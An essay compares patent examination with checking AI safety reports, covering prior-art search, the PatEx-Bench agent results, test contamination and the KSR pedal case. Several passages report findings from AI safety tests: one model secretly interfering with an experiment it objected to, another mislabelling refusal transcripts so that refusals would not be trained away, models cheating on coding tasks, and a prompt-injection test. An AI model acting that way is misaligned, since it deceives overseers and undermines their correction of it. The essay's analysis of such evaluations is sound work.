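# Patent examination as a precedent for checking AI-generated technical claims in safety reports

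## What a patent office checks, and what AI-written safety reports claim

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually until twenty years after filing. In exchange, the applicant publishes how the invention works. Applicants gain from broad patents, so patent offices check for themselves what is new. Examiners search for earlier work, compare it with the application and put their objections in writing. Outsiders may challenge the patent after it is granted.

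Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) also publish technical claims, in reports on how they tested a model and how dangerous they think it is. Like patent applicants, they have an interest in readers accepting their claims, and AI systems now produce much of the evidence. No published work compares patent examination and AI safety reporting as a whole, so the parallels between them are arguments rather than established findings.

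### One application, from filing to opposition

The legal core of a patent is its claims. A patent claim is a numbered sentence that defines exactly what the owner may stop others from doing. *Cup Holder* (1997), the United States patent of an inventor named Shaddy, has fourteen of them. Slightly reworded, claim 1 covers a cup holder with:

1. a ring of heat-insulating material, with inner and outer surfaces and upper and lower edges;
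2. a band around the inner surface that projects inwards;
3. a texture on the face of that band, which grips the cup by friction;
4. an inner surface that narrows from the top of the ring to the bottom;
5. a shoulder, some way below the upper edge, where the band stops.

Each item is a feature, meaning a part of the claim that can be checked separately. (US practice calls it a limitation.) One could divide the claim into slightly more or fewer features. At least on the literal wording, a holder falls under the claim only if it has all five features, so a holder with a smooth band does not. Every extra feature therefore narrows what the owner controls and makes it less likely that somebody else invented the same thing first.

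Suppose Shaddy had applied instead to the European Patent Office (EPO), whose patents can take effect in 40 member states. The application would have consisted of a request, a description, the claims, any drawings and an abstract. The EPO's *How to apply for a patent* compares the description to a recipe. The description must let a "skilled person", a practitioner of ordinary ability in the field, replicate the invention. Lawyers call this requirement sufficiency of disclosure, or enablement in the US. Filing and search cost at least €1,600, and applicants pay extra for claims beyond the fifteenth, which give examiners more to check.

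After the office checks the formalities, a search division looks for prior art, which is everything made available to the public before the application's effective date. This can include an old patent, a journal article or a cup holder on a shop shelf. The examiner lists the relevant documents in a search report and marks how each affects particular claims. X marks a document that defeats a claim alone, Y marks one that does so in combination with another document, and A marks one that is only background. The office normally issues the report within six months of filing, along with a written opinion on whether the application meets the legal requirements.

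At this point the examiner mainly applies two requirements, novelty and inventive step, which US law calls non-obviousness. A claim lacks novelty if a single earlier disclosure contains all its features, so one old ring with all five of Shaddy's features would be enough to defeat claim 1. If the old ring lacked only the texture, and a second document showed textured grips on tool handles, claim 1 would still be new. The examiner would then assess inventive step by asking whether the skilled person would have found it obvious to combine the two.

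An applicant who receives an unfavorable search report can withdraw the application before it is published. Otherwise the EPO publishes it 18 months after the first filing, and the applicant has six months from publication of the search report to request full examination. According to the EPO's *European Patent Guide*, three technically qualified examiners are then responsible for the application, though one normally handles the correspondence until a decision is due. Outsiders may submit evidence. The examiner raises objections, and the applicant responds with arguments or amendments, typically by moving a feature from the description into the claim. An amendment may not add matter that was not in the application as filed. These rounds can take one to three years, and anyone can read the letters in a public register.

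European Patent Office (EPO) figures show that 74.8% of the patents it granted in 2025 were granted within 48 months of filing. For nine months after grant, anyone may file an opposition asking the office to revoke or narrow the patent. Under the EPO guidelines, the opposition division can reject the opposition, maintain the patent in amended form, or revoke the patent. At most one member of the division may have worked on the grant, and that member may not chair the division. The losing side can appeal to an independent board.

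A published patent also becomes prior art for later applications. A later *Cup holder* patent includes Shaddy's device among the earlier ones and summarises its ring, band and shoulder almost feature by feature.

### Safety evaluation reports and their readers

A safety evaluation report sets out what tests of an AI model found and what risk follows. The model's developer usually writes it. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) traces these reports back to the model card, a short note on a model's intended use and test data. They are now much longer. The card for Claude 4, which the US developer Anthropic released in 2025, has 124 pages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, has more than 200.

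Anthropic publishes a system card with each model, covering the model's abilities, its safeguards and the decision to deploy it. It also publishes risk reports, on a separate schedule, that cover all its models together. Anthropic ran most of the tests for the September 2026 system card in-house, with contributions from outside evaluators such as METR.

Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, counts regulators, journalists, business customers and the developers' own safety committees among the readers of safety reports. Some of them act on what they read. OpenAI's policy requires strong safeguards before deploying a model that crosses a "high" capability threshold, so a test result can delay a launch. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological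 and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also ties its risk assessments to a compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

### What AI agents supply

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as search, code and files. Agents already contributed to the 2025 reports. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had sections on an "automated behavioral audit" and on "autonomous follow-up investigations". By September 2026, the audit included about 4,100 sessions for each model under test, based on some 2,100 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten. An investigator model played the users, invented tools and their results, and could rewind a conversation to try a different approach. A judge model then scored the transcript on several dozen dimensions, including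 fraud and flattery. Claude Mythos 5 and a variant of it with weaker safety training were the investigators, and Mythos 5 was also the judge.

People read hundreds of transcripts, but the alignment assessment generated tens of thousands in total. Most of its scores therefore come from an AI's reading of a conversation that another AI staged.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used a multi-model system whose agents run on models from different developers. They tested the models with Petri, an open-source tool in which an auditor agent puts a target model through a simulated job. They ran each scenario 20 times per model, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sorted the transcripts by outcome. In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with an experiment it had objected to in 19 of 20 runs, and hid the interference in 11. The researchers read transcripts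 to choose their case studies, but the frequencies come from GPT-5.5's classifications.

The same team found a reason to check such judges. They gave several models 18 transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an operator's instruction, and asked them to label each one compliant or non-compliant. The right label was always non-compliant. When the prompt added that a non-compliant label would be used to train such refusals away, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of calls. When the prompt attached that consequence to the compliant label instead, the figure fell to 3.3%. A stricter definition of compliance brought Opus 4.8 back to the right label in 92.2% of calls. The transcripts concerned mass surveillance and distress in AI systems, which the team picked because Claude models tend to treat these subjects as morally important. Anthropic used Opus 4.8 to screen Mythos 5.1's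 training for cheating. Cheating at coding tasks has much less moral pull than mass surveillance, so the error may well not carry over, but that would need to be tested.

The reports also contain prose written by AI. Before publishing the September card, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 a near-final draft of the alignment section and access to many internal discussion channels, and asked whether the draft misrepresented anything important. In its answer, which is printed in the card, Mythos 5 found the draft accurate, reported that the figures it had spot-checked matched the underlying data, and listed some omissions, including two incidents related to one that the card describes. Anthropic replied in the card that it needed a third party's approval to describe those two. Anthropic had included a review under the same heading in a June 2026 card. The September review does not identify most of the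 figures that Mythos 5 checked, so an outsider cannot repeat the check. Mythos 5 had also been the judge in the assessment it was reviewing.

The public record does not show how much of the card's own text, analysis code or charts an AI wrote. In one biology test, models wrote their own programs to predict how RNA sequences would perform and then reported on their methods, but the test was evaluating that analysis. AI authorship is therefore well documented for the evidence and for one short review, but any claim that an AI wrote the rest is a guess.

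### Four kinds of claim

Samadi judges these documents by whether a reader can follow how a test result led to a public statement about risk. Anyone checking a report also needs to know what kind of statement they are reading, because different kinds fail in different ways. Four kinds of statement make up most of the September card.

Measured results are the most common kind of claim. Anthropic states that Mythos 5.1 cheated successfully in about 0.06% of training episodes on a family of coding tasks, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. Such a claim can be wrong because the measurement was bad or because a good measurement was given the wrong label. The second fault is misattribution. Gray Swan, a security firm that tests Anthropic's models, discovered that runs it had labelled "without thinking" in earlier cards had used the models' extended reasoning, because a default setting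 had changed. Anthropic also corrected its *System Card* (2026) for the preceding models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two days after publication, because it had listed the wrong effort setting for Fable 5's best result on one benchmark.

Other statements concern whether something is new or goes beyond what is already public. Some have low stakes, such as the claim that a model set a benchmark record, but in biology they help determine which safeguards a model needs. Anthropic's upper threshold for chemical and biological weapons concerns help with novel weapons, and one of the company's reasons for placing Mythos 5.1 below it is that the model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new. Experts rated the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (insights on a par with a world-leading specialist), and the biology experts' median rating was 2. The rubric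 requires only a rating, whereas a patent examiner who thinks an idea is old has to name the document that contains it.

Causal explanations take more work to check. In one coding test, Gray Swan's attacker hid instructions in material that the model had to process. Fable 5.1 followed them in 9.26% of attempts and Claude Opus 5 in 2.68%. Anthropic attributes the gap almost entirely to a safety filter that hands suspicious requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The older model answered 95% of Fable 5.1's requests and followed the hidden instructions in 9.77% of them, while no attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Multiplying 95% by 9.77% gives 9.3%, very near the measured rate. But Opus 5 also passed 57% of its requests to Opus 4.8, and the same calculation gives an expected rate of at least 5.6%, double the measured one. The filter does not pick requests at random,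 so the ones it diverts from Opus 5 may be easier to withstand. Anthropic's explanation may be right, but the published figures are not enough to tell.

Conclusions about risk draw on these measurements, but no single number determines them. A version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the model scored near the top of what the test could measure and because Claude simulated the targets. That judgement is defensible, but Anthropic wants to release the model, and a reader can accept every measurement and still disagree with the conclusion.

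Patent examination bears directly on only one of these four kinds, the claim that something is new. The examiner of Shaddy's application checks whether anyone had disclosed such a ring before and whether it would have been obvious. The examiner does not build the ring and test it, and ordinarily accepts the applicant's account of how well it works. The reader of a safety report mostly needs to know whether a statement is true, whoever made it first. An earlier document describing the same ring would defeat the patent claim, whereas an earlier, independent measurement of the same cheating rate would be a reason to believe Anthropic's 0.06%. To check that figure directly, someone would have to go through the training episodes, which Anthropic holds.

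## Searching for earlier work

An examiner judges both novelty and inventive step by comparing the claim with earlier work. Finding that work is a patent office's first technical task on an application.

### From cut-off date to search report

The examiner first fixes a cut-off date, because later documents cannot count against the claim. This is normally the filing date, but an applicant who filed for the same invention elsewhere within the previous twelve months can claim that earlier date, known as the priority date. Suppose Shaddy filed in the US in March and at the EPO the following January. A rival cup holder that went on sale in June would count against claim 1 only if Shaddy's right to the March date were invalid. Under the EPO's *9.2 Categories of documents (X, Y, P, A, D, etc.)* for international applications, an examiner who does not yet have the March papers assumes that the March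 date is valid. Documents from between the two dates still go into the report, marked P, in case they matter later.

Next the examiner reads the claims with the description and drawings to see what each feature means and which features might be new. The examiner would expect to find an earlier insulating ring for cups quickly, because the idea is simple, and would concentrate on the textured band and the shoulder. The search also has to cover the dependent claims, which add features to an earlier claim, because the applicant can fall back on them if claim 1 fails.

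Patent offices classify documents by subject, so an examiner can choose the relevant classes before entering any search terms. The EPO and the US patent office jointly run the Cooperative Patent Classification, in which the code A47G 23/02 covers glass and bottle holders and B65D 81/38 covers packaging with thermal insulation. An examiner who looks through those classes can find a cup sleeve whatever its inventor called it. Classification takes a lot of labour, and the EPO classified 582,713 documents in 2025.

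Searching by words is less dependable because patents can describe the same thing in different terms. *Evaluating Prior Art Search with Large Language Models* (Chikkamath, Andersson and Endres, 2026) gives the example of a "wireless power transfer system", which other patents describe as "inductive charging" or "resonant coupling". Inventors may also deliberately choose unusual terms to make an invention look newer. For Shaddy's textured band, an examiner would also search for "ribs", "knurling" and "non-slip lining". For the ring, the examiner would also try "sleeve", "jacket" and "collar".

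Examiners search 376 million documents. Of these, 168 million are patent publications, and the rest are journal articles, technical standards and other non-patent literature. Just over 28% of the EPO's 2025 search reports cited non-patent literature, and over half cited a Chinese, Japanese or Korean patent document. An automated tool called PreSearch suggests candidate documents before the examiner begins, and a language model has refined its queries since 2025. epi Information's *Searching for prior art in the age of AI* describes other tools that convert each document into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. These tools can find a match that shares no keywords with the claim.

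The examiner reads promising results as they come in and adjusts the search. Under the EPO's *2.4 Reformulation of the subject of the search*, the examiner can switch to other classes or follow up the documents that a relevant document cites.

The examiner then marks how each document found relates to the claims. The EPO's *9.3 Relationship between documents and claims* gives a sample entry for a single patent application from 1990, marked X for claim 1, Y for claims 2 to 5 and A for the remaining claims. The same document can therefore defeat a broad claim, help to defeat a narrower one and leave a third unaffected. The entry also lists the relevant column, lines and figures, so an applicant who disagrees knows which passages to dispute.

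The search report omits much of what the examiner finds. xepc.eu's copy of another EPO guideline, *GL B IV 3.1 Preparation of the search report*, requires the examiner to cite the most relevant documents. The examiner may cite a less relevant one only if it concerns an aspect of the invention that the chosen documents don't cover.

An examiner can stop searching after finding documents that plainly show the whole invention is old, apart from trivial details. Under the EPO's *2. Search strategy*, the examiner can also stop when the chance of finding anything more is too small to justify the work.

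### Why a search can defeat novelty but never prove it

When an examiner stops searching because more work isn't worth the effort, a document that defeats the claim may still exist. A novelty claim covers everything anyone has ever made public. Even a thousand old rings that each lack a feature would not confirm Shaddy's claim, because the next one might have all five and refute it.

Examiners also leave parts of the collection unsearched on purpose. xepc.eu's *GL B III 2.2 Effectiveness and efficiency of the search* allows this where the likelihood of finding anything relevant is negligible. Much prior art is not in any collection. A cup holder that one shop sold for one summer counts as prior art, but an examiner would be very lucky to find it. Under European law, an earlier European application can also defeat the novelty of a later one even if it was still secret when the later one was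 filed. Some of these earlier applications cannot yet be found on the day of the search, so examiners have to look again before grant.

A clean search report supports, at most, the conclusion that a competent person looked in certain places and found nothing. It helps if the report names those places. *Patent Factsheets*, from the United Kingdom's patent office, reproduces a typical search report, which lists the places searched as British, European, international and US patent documents in two subject classes.

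### How much examiners miss

In 2025, 83.0% of the EPO's search reports cited at least one document that counted against the novelty or inventive step of at least one claim. Another 16.2% cited only background documents. The EPO takes these figures, and their steadiness over the years, as a sign that its searches are robust, but the figures are weaker evidence than that suggests. One weak claim out of fifteen is enough to put an application among the 83.0%, and applicants have good reason to draft claim 1 broadly, since they can narrow it later. The rate would also stay steady if examiners missed the same share of documents every year. The 16.2% includes both inventions that really are new and inventions for which the examiner overlooked a document that would have defeated them, and readers can't distinguish the two using the search report.

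To estimate how often examiners miss earlier work, the EPO has Directorate Quality Audit, an internal unit separate from the examining departments, check a random sample of finished searches. The audit takes place after the examiner's colleagues and manager have checked the search but before it goes to the applicant, so the office can still correct a bad search. The auditors found more relevant prior art than the examiner had cited in 2.8% of the files, against a target of below 4%. They disagreed with the assessment of novelty or inventive step in 5.0% of files, and their most frequent complaint, in 8.5%, was that the written opinion was too strict.

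The office chooses sample sizes that keep the margin of error to at most 2.5 percentage points at 95% confidence. At the maximum margin, the range around the 2.8% estimate would be 0.3% to 5.3%.

A larger uncertainty comes from documents that nobody found. An auditor with the same databases and similar training will tend to miss a document for the same reason the examiner did, such as unusual wording or misclassification. The true share of searches that missed a closer document is 5.6% if auditors notice half of these misses, and 11.2% if they notice a quarter. One way to measure the auditors' hit rate would be to slip in files where a defeating document is already known, for instance from a later court case.

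The auditors also work for the office whose searches they grade, and outsiders review far fewer files. In 2025, joint panels of EPO experts and European patent attorneys reviewed 36 searches and found that several should have dealt more fully with the dependent claims.

### AI agents as searchers: PatEx-Bench

AI agents can also search for earlier work, and their misses are easier to count when a human examiner has already done the search. *Novel or Not?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces PatEx-Bench, a test built from 1,000 US patent applications as originally filed, each paired with the examiner's first letter about it. Those letters cite 2,946 patents and 178 scientific papers, or about three documents per application. The team put all of these into a collection of 1,011,901 patents and 52,105 papers, so an agent could in principle find every one.

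The agent receives an application and may search only documents from before the application's filing date. It has three search tools: one matches exact combinations of words, one ranks documents by keyword using a method called BM25, and one compares meanings using vectors. Search results show little more than a title and abstract, so the agent has to open a document to see more. It must write its own examiner's letter within 50 steps, with a decision, the legal grounds and a list of references.

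Wang and colleagues then measure the agent's recall of the examiner's references at three stages. Searched recall is the share that appeared anywhere in the agent's search results, visited recall is the share the agent opened, and selected recall is the share it relied on in its letter. If an examiner cited three documents, and two appeared in the agent's results but the agent opened and cited only one, it would score 67%, 33% and 33%. The published figures average these scores over all applications. Decision accuracy is a separate measure of how often the agent's decision matched the examiner's.

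The team ran 13 models, including PatEx-Agent, a small one that it trained itself. Seven of them scored as follows, in per cent:

| Model | Decision accuracy | Searched recall | Visited recall | Selected recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.0 | 48.7 | 35.6 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 85.6 | 41.4 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.6 | 41.6 | 28.7 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 79.9 | 44.1 | 26.8 | 24.7 |
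| Qwen3.6-27B | 87.6 | 35.5 | 21.8 | 19.5 |
| PatEx-Agent-4B | 82.9 | 38.7 | 23.2 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 69.7 | 23.2 | 12.1 | 12.0 |

Claude Opus 5 did best on all three recall measures but still ended up with less than a third of the examiners' references. Most of the loss occurred during search, where more than half of the references never appeared in its results. It lost another 13 percentage points on documents that it retrieved but did not open, and 3 on documents that it opened but left out. PatEmbed-Large, a semantic search model for patents, did about as well at the search stage without an agent. Its first 100 results contained 46.0% of the cited patents, compared with 45.7% for the first 100 that Opus 5's searches returned.

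Training Qwen3.5-4B on about 3,000 example searches by a larger model produced PatEx-Agent and raised searched recall from 23.2% to 38.7%. The choice of examples mattered, since training on 3,000 searches drawn at random from the same pool did not change selected recall.

Opus 5's decision accuracy of 87.0% is far higher than its 32.4%, but it is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the applications in the sample were rejected. An agent that rejected every application without searching would score exactly that share. The share is likely to be high, because first letters from examiners mostly contain objections. At the EPO, over 92% of written opinions in 2025 raised at least one. Wang and colleagues report no score for an agent that always rejects, though they warn that decision accuracy alone is a poor measure of examination. Their results support this warning, since Qwen3.6-27B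 made the most accurate decisions of all 13 models but kept only 19.5% of the references. Separate error rates for applications the examiner allowed and those the examiner rejected would be more informative.

The recall figures may understate the agents' performance. An examiner who has one good document has little need to cite another that discloses the same thing, so an agent that finds the second one gets no credit for it. The EPO's selective citing shows how much choice can go into a citation list, though US examiners follow their own rules. Wang and colleagues do not measure how often a second examiner would pick the same references, so 32.4% could be far below human performance or fairly close to it. However, the test is easier than a real search. The EPO holds over 160 times as many patent publications as the benchmark, so the right document is harder to find there. Asking examiners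 to grade the documents that only the agents cited would resolve much of this uncertainty.

No OpenAI or Google model ran as an agent. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash only judged the letters' quality, alongside Claude Opus 4.7, which therefore graded its own work. The team also left out OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The share of references kept was 6 points higher for Opus 5 than for Opus 4.7, so the scores probably understate what the newest agents can do.

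High scores on patent benchmarks also deserve suspicion. Chikkamath and colleagues argue that they often reflect the benchmark's design more than skill at searching. Their clearest case is the US patent office's competition on the website Kaggle. Entrants received a patent and the 50 patents that an AI model had rated most similar to it, and had to write a query of at most 50 words and operators that retrieved those 50. The top six teams scored between 95.9 and 99.9 out of 100. One trick was to join words with hyphens so that a long query counted as a single word. Because the office had published all the matches, the teams also had the answers and could look for word combinations that occurred in exactly one of the target patents. When Chikkamath and colleagues rebuilt the sixth-placed entry, it scored 72.7. The same queries scored 15.0 on a different search engine.

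They also criticise MoZIP, a set of tests on intellectual property, because its patent-matching task is multiple choice and so doesn't test search. PatEx-Bench avoids these faults because its agents search a large collection, its answers come from human examiners, and its results include ordinary search engines for comparison. But the examiners' letters are public records, and a commercial model may have read some of them in training. Wang and colleagues kept the test applications out of their own agent's training data but could not do the same for Claude or DeepSeek.

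### When the test answers were already public

AI developers call this problem contamination. A model trained on the test questions or answers can score well through memorization, and its score then doesn't reflect the ability the test is meant to measure.

Contamination resembles earlier disclosure in patent law, and most of the patent search procedure also applies to it. The cut-off date is the day the model's training data ends, or the day of the test if the model could use the web during it. The search terms are the questions and answers, with their translations and paraphrases. A developer could also use the patent citation codes: X for a document that contains a question with its answer, Y for documents that reveal the answer only when combined, and A for a text on the same subject.

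The comparison fails here because a match proves less for a test question than for a patent. A patent examiner needs to show only that the old ring was public, whether or not Shaddy ever saw it. Finding a test question on a public website is only grounds for suspicion, since the model may never have trained on that page, or may have trained on it and retained nothing useful. The developer holds the training data and could search it to find out whether the page was included. The developer can also score the model again without the suspect questions and see how far the result falls.

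Whether contamination overstates or understates the risk in a safety report depends on the test. Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is, so it overstates the risk in a test of dangerous biological knowledge. In a test of behaviour it may understate the risk, because a model trained on text about a published scenario may recognise the scenario and behave well for that reason.

Developers vary in how much they disclose about contamination. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Anthropic gave more information on contamination than the other two companies, but it had stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data. A developer's statement that it found little contamination has the same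 limits as a clean search report. Readers can weigh it only if the developer also explains what it looked for and where.

### When a "new" result is already in the literature

A dispute over GPT-5 in October 2025 was about the difference between failing to find earlier work and there being none. The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues them on a website that marks each as open or solved. Erdős stated some problems ambiguously, so Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each (Quanta Magazine, 2026), much as a patent examiner has to interpret a claim.

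Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had identified solutions to ten problems that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, a vice president of the company, then announced that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems. The Decoder reported that "open" on the site meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

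GPT-5 searched very well to find ten solutions that the keeper of the list had missed. Olson (2025) undersells this in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, a Bloomberg column, by writing that the model had simply scraped answers off the internet. In patent terms, GPT-5 had found X citations against the claim that nobody had solved these problems, but Weil announced them as inventions.

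AI systems have since solved some Erdős problems that really were open. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* counts 1,217 problems on the site, of which 652 remain unsolved. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, picked 68 that were open in August 2026 and had five AI systems try to settle them, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two problems. The systems had to write their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. This check shows whether a proof is correct, but knowing whether it is new still depends on how well people have searched the literature.

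OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists as a well-defined mathematical object falls somewhere between a rediscovery and a wholly original result. The company submitted it to a committee of five outside experts chaired by the physicist David Gross. In November 2026, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the earlier work on which the construction rests "is not properly credited". Unlike a patent examiner, they did not name the earlier works in that statement, so readers cannot tell from it how much of the construction was old.

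The committee also had to check whether OpenAI had proved the theorem it announced, which was the hard part, since a computer had already checked the logic. The formal theorem that the company first offered as the test of its result was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. Afterwards, the committee favoured holding such material back for a short, fixed period so that it could be released with an account of what it establishes. But it left that rule to the wider physics community and immediately released everything else it had, marked as unassessed.

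Some disputes involve work that a literature search cannot find. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that the dispute over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof concerned outside mathematicians' unpublished research. Such research would not count as prior art. A search can also turn up too much. Crouch's *Discerning Signal from Noise* warns of a flood of AI-generated and often speculative documents in the prior art. A hurried checker could read a paper that merely asserts a result and conclude that somebody had already established it.

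As a patent applicant, Shaddy wants the cup holder to be new, but developers writing safety reports often have the opposite interest. Anthropic, for example, has a commercial reason to find that its model's biological ideas are old. A claim that an idea is old is easier to check than a claim that it is new, because one document is enough to prove it. If reviewers had to name the paper, as examiners do, another expert could read it and confirm the match. For weapons-related ideas, the list of papers would be dangerous to publish, so it would have to go to a regulator or some other restricted reader.

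## Comparing a claim with earlier work: novelty and inventive step

After a search turns up earlier documents, the examiner compares them with the claim. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *KSR International Co. v. Teleflex Inc.* (2007) shows where this gets difficult, because the courts involved largely agreed about what the earlier documents contained but disagreed about what followed from them.

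The case concerned accelerator pedals. In older cars, the pedal pulls a cable that opens the engine's throttle. In newer ones, a computer opens the throttle, so the pedal needs an electronic sensor to report its position. Some pedals slide towards or away from the driver so people of different heights can reach them. Claim 4 of a patent by Steven Engelgau covers a sliding pedal with a sensor.

### The feature table

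To test novelty, an examiner splits the claim into features and looks for them in one earlier document at a time. Here is claim 4, reworded and compared with two older patents as the Supreme Court described them. Asano's patent is for an adjustable pedal, and Smith's is about where to put a pedal sensor.

| Feature of claim 4 | In Asano? | In Smith? |
|---|---|---|
| A support that attaches to the vehicle | Yes | Yes |
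| A pedal that slides forwards and backwards relative to the support | Yes | No |
| A pivot that stays in place while the pedal slides | Yes | No |
| An electronic sensor attached to the support | No | Yes |
| The sensor reads the pedal's position at the pivot | No | Unclear |

Each column has at least one "no", so claim 4 is new over both patents. One "no" per column is enough, however trivial the missing feature. A pedal built exactly as Asano described has no sensor, so claim 4 doesn't cover it. Asano therefore hadn't already given the public what Engelgau was claiming.

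The examiner can't fill the gaps in Asano's column with entries from Smith's. Under the EPO's *Part G*, examiners can't combine separate items of prior art when assessing novelty. They can't combine separate items within one document either, unless the document suggests doing so. In an example from the EPO's *4. Determining the disclosure of the relevant prior art*, a catalogue showed two pairs of shears, and the Board of Appeal refused to combine their features into a third pair.

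Filling in a cell can still take judgement. The examiner has to consider the whole document, not just its worked examples, and an applicant can't use a vague word to make an old thing look different. Numerical ranges are harder. If an old document gives a temperature of 20 to 80 degrees and the claim says 40 to 45, an examiner could argue either that the claimed range is new or that it isn't. The law firm Marks & Clerk counts a new approach to such sub-ranges among the most significant changes in the EPO's 2026 guidelines.

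### Inventive step at the EPO

With novelty as the only test, anyone could patent Asano's pedal with an extra bolt. The requirement of an inventive step is there to stop this. The EPO's *D. Inventive step* describes the office's method, the problem-solution approach, in four stages. Applied to claim 4, they might go like this:

1. **Choose the closest prior art.** According to the EPO's *Chapter VII*, this is the single reference that makes the most promising starting point, usually one with a similar purpose. Asano is a good candidate, since it has three of the five features.
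2. **Work out what the differences achieve.** Claim 4 adds a sensor that sits on the support and reads the pivot. The pedal can now control an electronic throttle. Because the sensor stays still when the driver moves the pedal, its wires don't rub and wear out.
3. **State the objective technical problem.** xepc.eu defines this as the task of modifying the closest prior art to obtain those effects. Here the task is to make Asano's pedal work with an electronic throttle without wearing out the wires. The inventor may have had something else in mind, and Engelgau in fact wanted a simpler, smaller and cheaper pedal.
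4. **Ask whether the skilled person would have reached the claim.** It isn't enough that they could have. Under the EPO's *Chapter VII*, something in the prior art must have prompted them to do it, though an implicit prompt will do. Smith recommends putting the sensor on a fixed part of the pedal assembly to protect the wires, and Asano's pivot is a fixed part. Claim 4 looks obvious.

Whether an invention seems obvious depends a lot on how the examiner words the problem. "Attach a sensor to Asano's fixed pivot" already includes the solution, but if the problem is only to "make an adjustable pedal cheaper", Smith's advice about wires is not much help. Under the EPO's *PCT Part G*, having to combine several disclosures with the closest one may be a sign that the invention wasn't obvious.

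### Graham, KSR and the pedal

American courts decide whether a claim was obvious using a framework from the Supreme Court's 1966 decision in *Graham v. John Deere*. They establish what the prior art contains, how the claim differs from it, and what level of skill was ordinary in the field. They may also consider evidence such as the invention's commercial success, how long people had wanted a solution, and whether others had tried and failed.

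The US patent office had rejected a broader version of Engelgau's claim as an obvious combination of Smith and Redding's adjustable pedal. It allowed claim 4 because that claim requires a fixed pivot, and the pivot in Redding's pedal moves. Engelgau had not listed Asano among the earlier patents, and the office did not consider it.

Teleflex, which held the exclusive licence, later sued its rival KSR for infringement. The trial court did consider Asano. It defined ordinary skill as a degree in mechanical engineering, or equivalent experience, plus familiarity with pedal controls, and ruled that claim 4 was obvious. The appeals court reversed. It applied a "teaching, suggestion, or motivation" test, which required a specific reason to combine the documents, and found none, partly because Asano addressed a different problem. Asano's design was meant to keep the force needed to press the pedal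 the same wherever the driver set it.

The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously sided with KSR. It held that any need known in the field can supply a reason to combine documents, whatever problem those documents were meant to solve. It described the skilled person as "a person of ordinary creativity, not an automaton". Carmakers were moving to electronic throttles, so designers had good reason to add sensors to existing pedals. They could also have reached the same design by starting from Rixon, an adjustable pedal with a sensor in the footpad and a known problem with chafing wires.

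To show that a combination of old parts is obvious, a challenger still needs a reason for combining them, because most inventions consist of known parts. The Court said that courts should make this analysis explicit. It contrasted the pedal with a battery that it had found not obvious in a 1966 case, *United States v. Adams*. The battery used water instead of the usual acid, with electrodes of magnesium and cuprous chloride. Earlier documents had warned about the risks of such electrodes, and the parts worked together unexpectedly well.

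### Hindsight

An examiner chooses Asano and Smith after reading claim 4. The designer who is supposed to have combined them had to pick them out of everything else known about pedals, without having seen the claim. The EPO's *Chapter VII* reminds examiners that they already knew what the invention was when they searched. Once somebody has had an idea, others can often construct a series of easy-looking steps that leads to it from something old.

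The problem-solution approach is partly a defence against hindsight. Examiners start from one realistic document, which limits their freedom to pick convenient pieces of earlier work. They then ask what the skilled person *would* have done, which rules out steps that nobody had a reason to take. The American appeals court's test had a similar purpose. The Supreme Court accepted that hindsight was a danger but rejected rigid rules that prevented the use of common sense.

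Hindsight can also favour the patent owner. Teleflex argued that Asano's pedal was too bulky and expensive to be worth adding a sensor to. The Court replied that the evidence showed only that Asano was less efficient than Engelgau's design, which nobody had seen at the time.

Evidence from before the invention is less exposed to hindsight. If competent people spent years failing to solve a problem, a later argument that the answer was easy is hard to believe. A more direct safeguard would be to give the problem and the closest earlier document to someone who has never seen the claim, and see what they suggest. A language model trained only on text from before the filing date could do this thousands of times. The frequency of matches with the claim would matter, because one match in a thousand attempts would show little more than that the skilled person *could* have reached the invention.

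### Which judgement is more stable

In the pedal case, nobody materially disputed the content of the prior art, the scope of the claim or the level of ordinary skill, but two courts found the claim obvious and one did not. This single case may not be typical, because the Supreme Court tends to take cases that lower courts find difficult.

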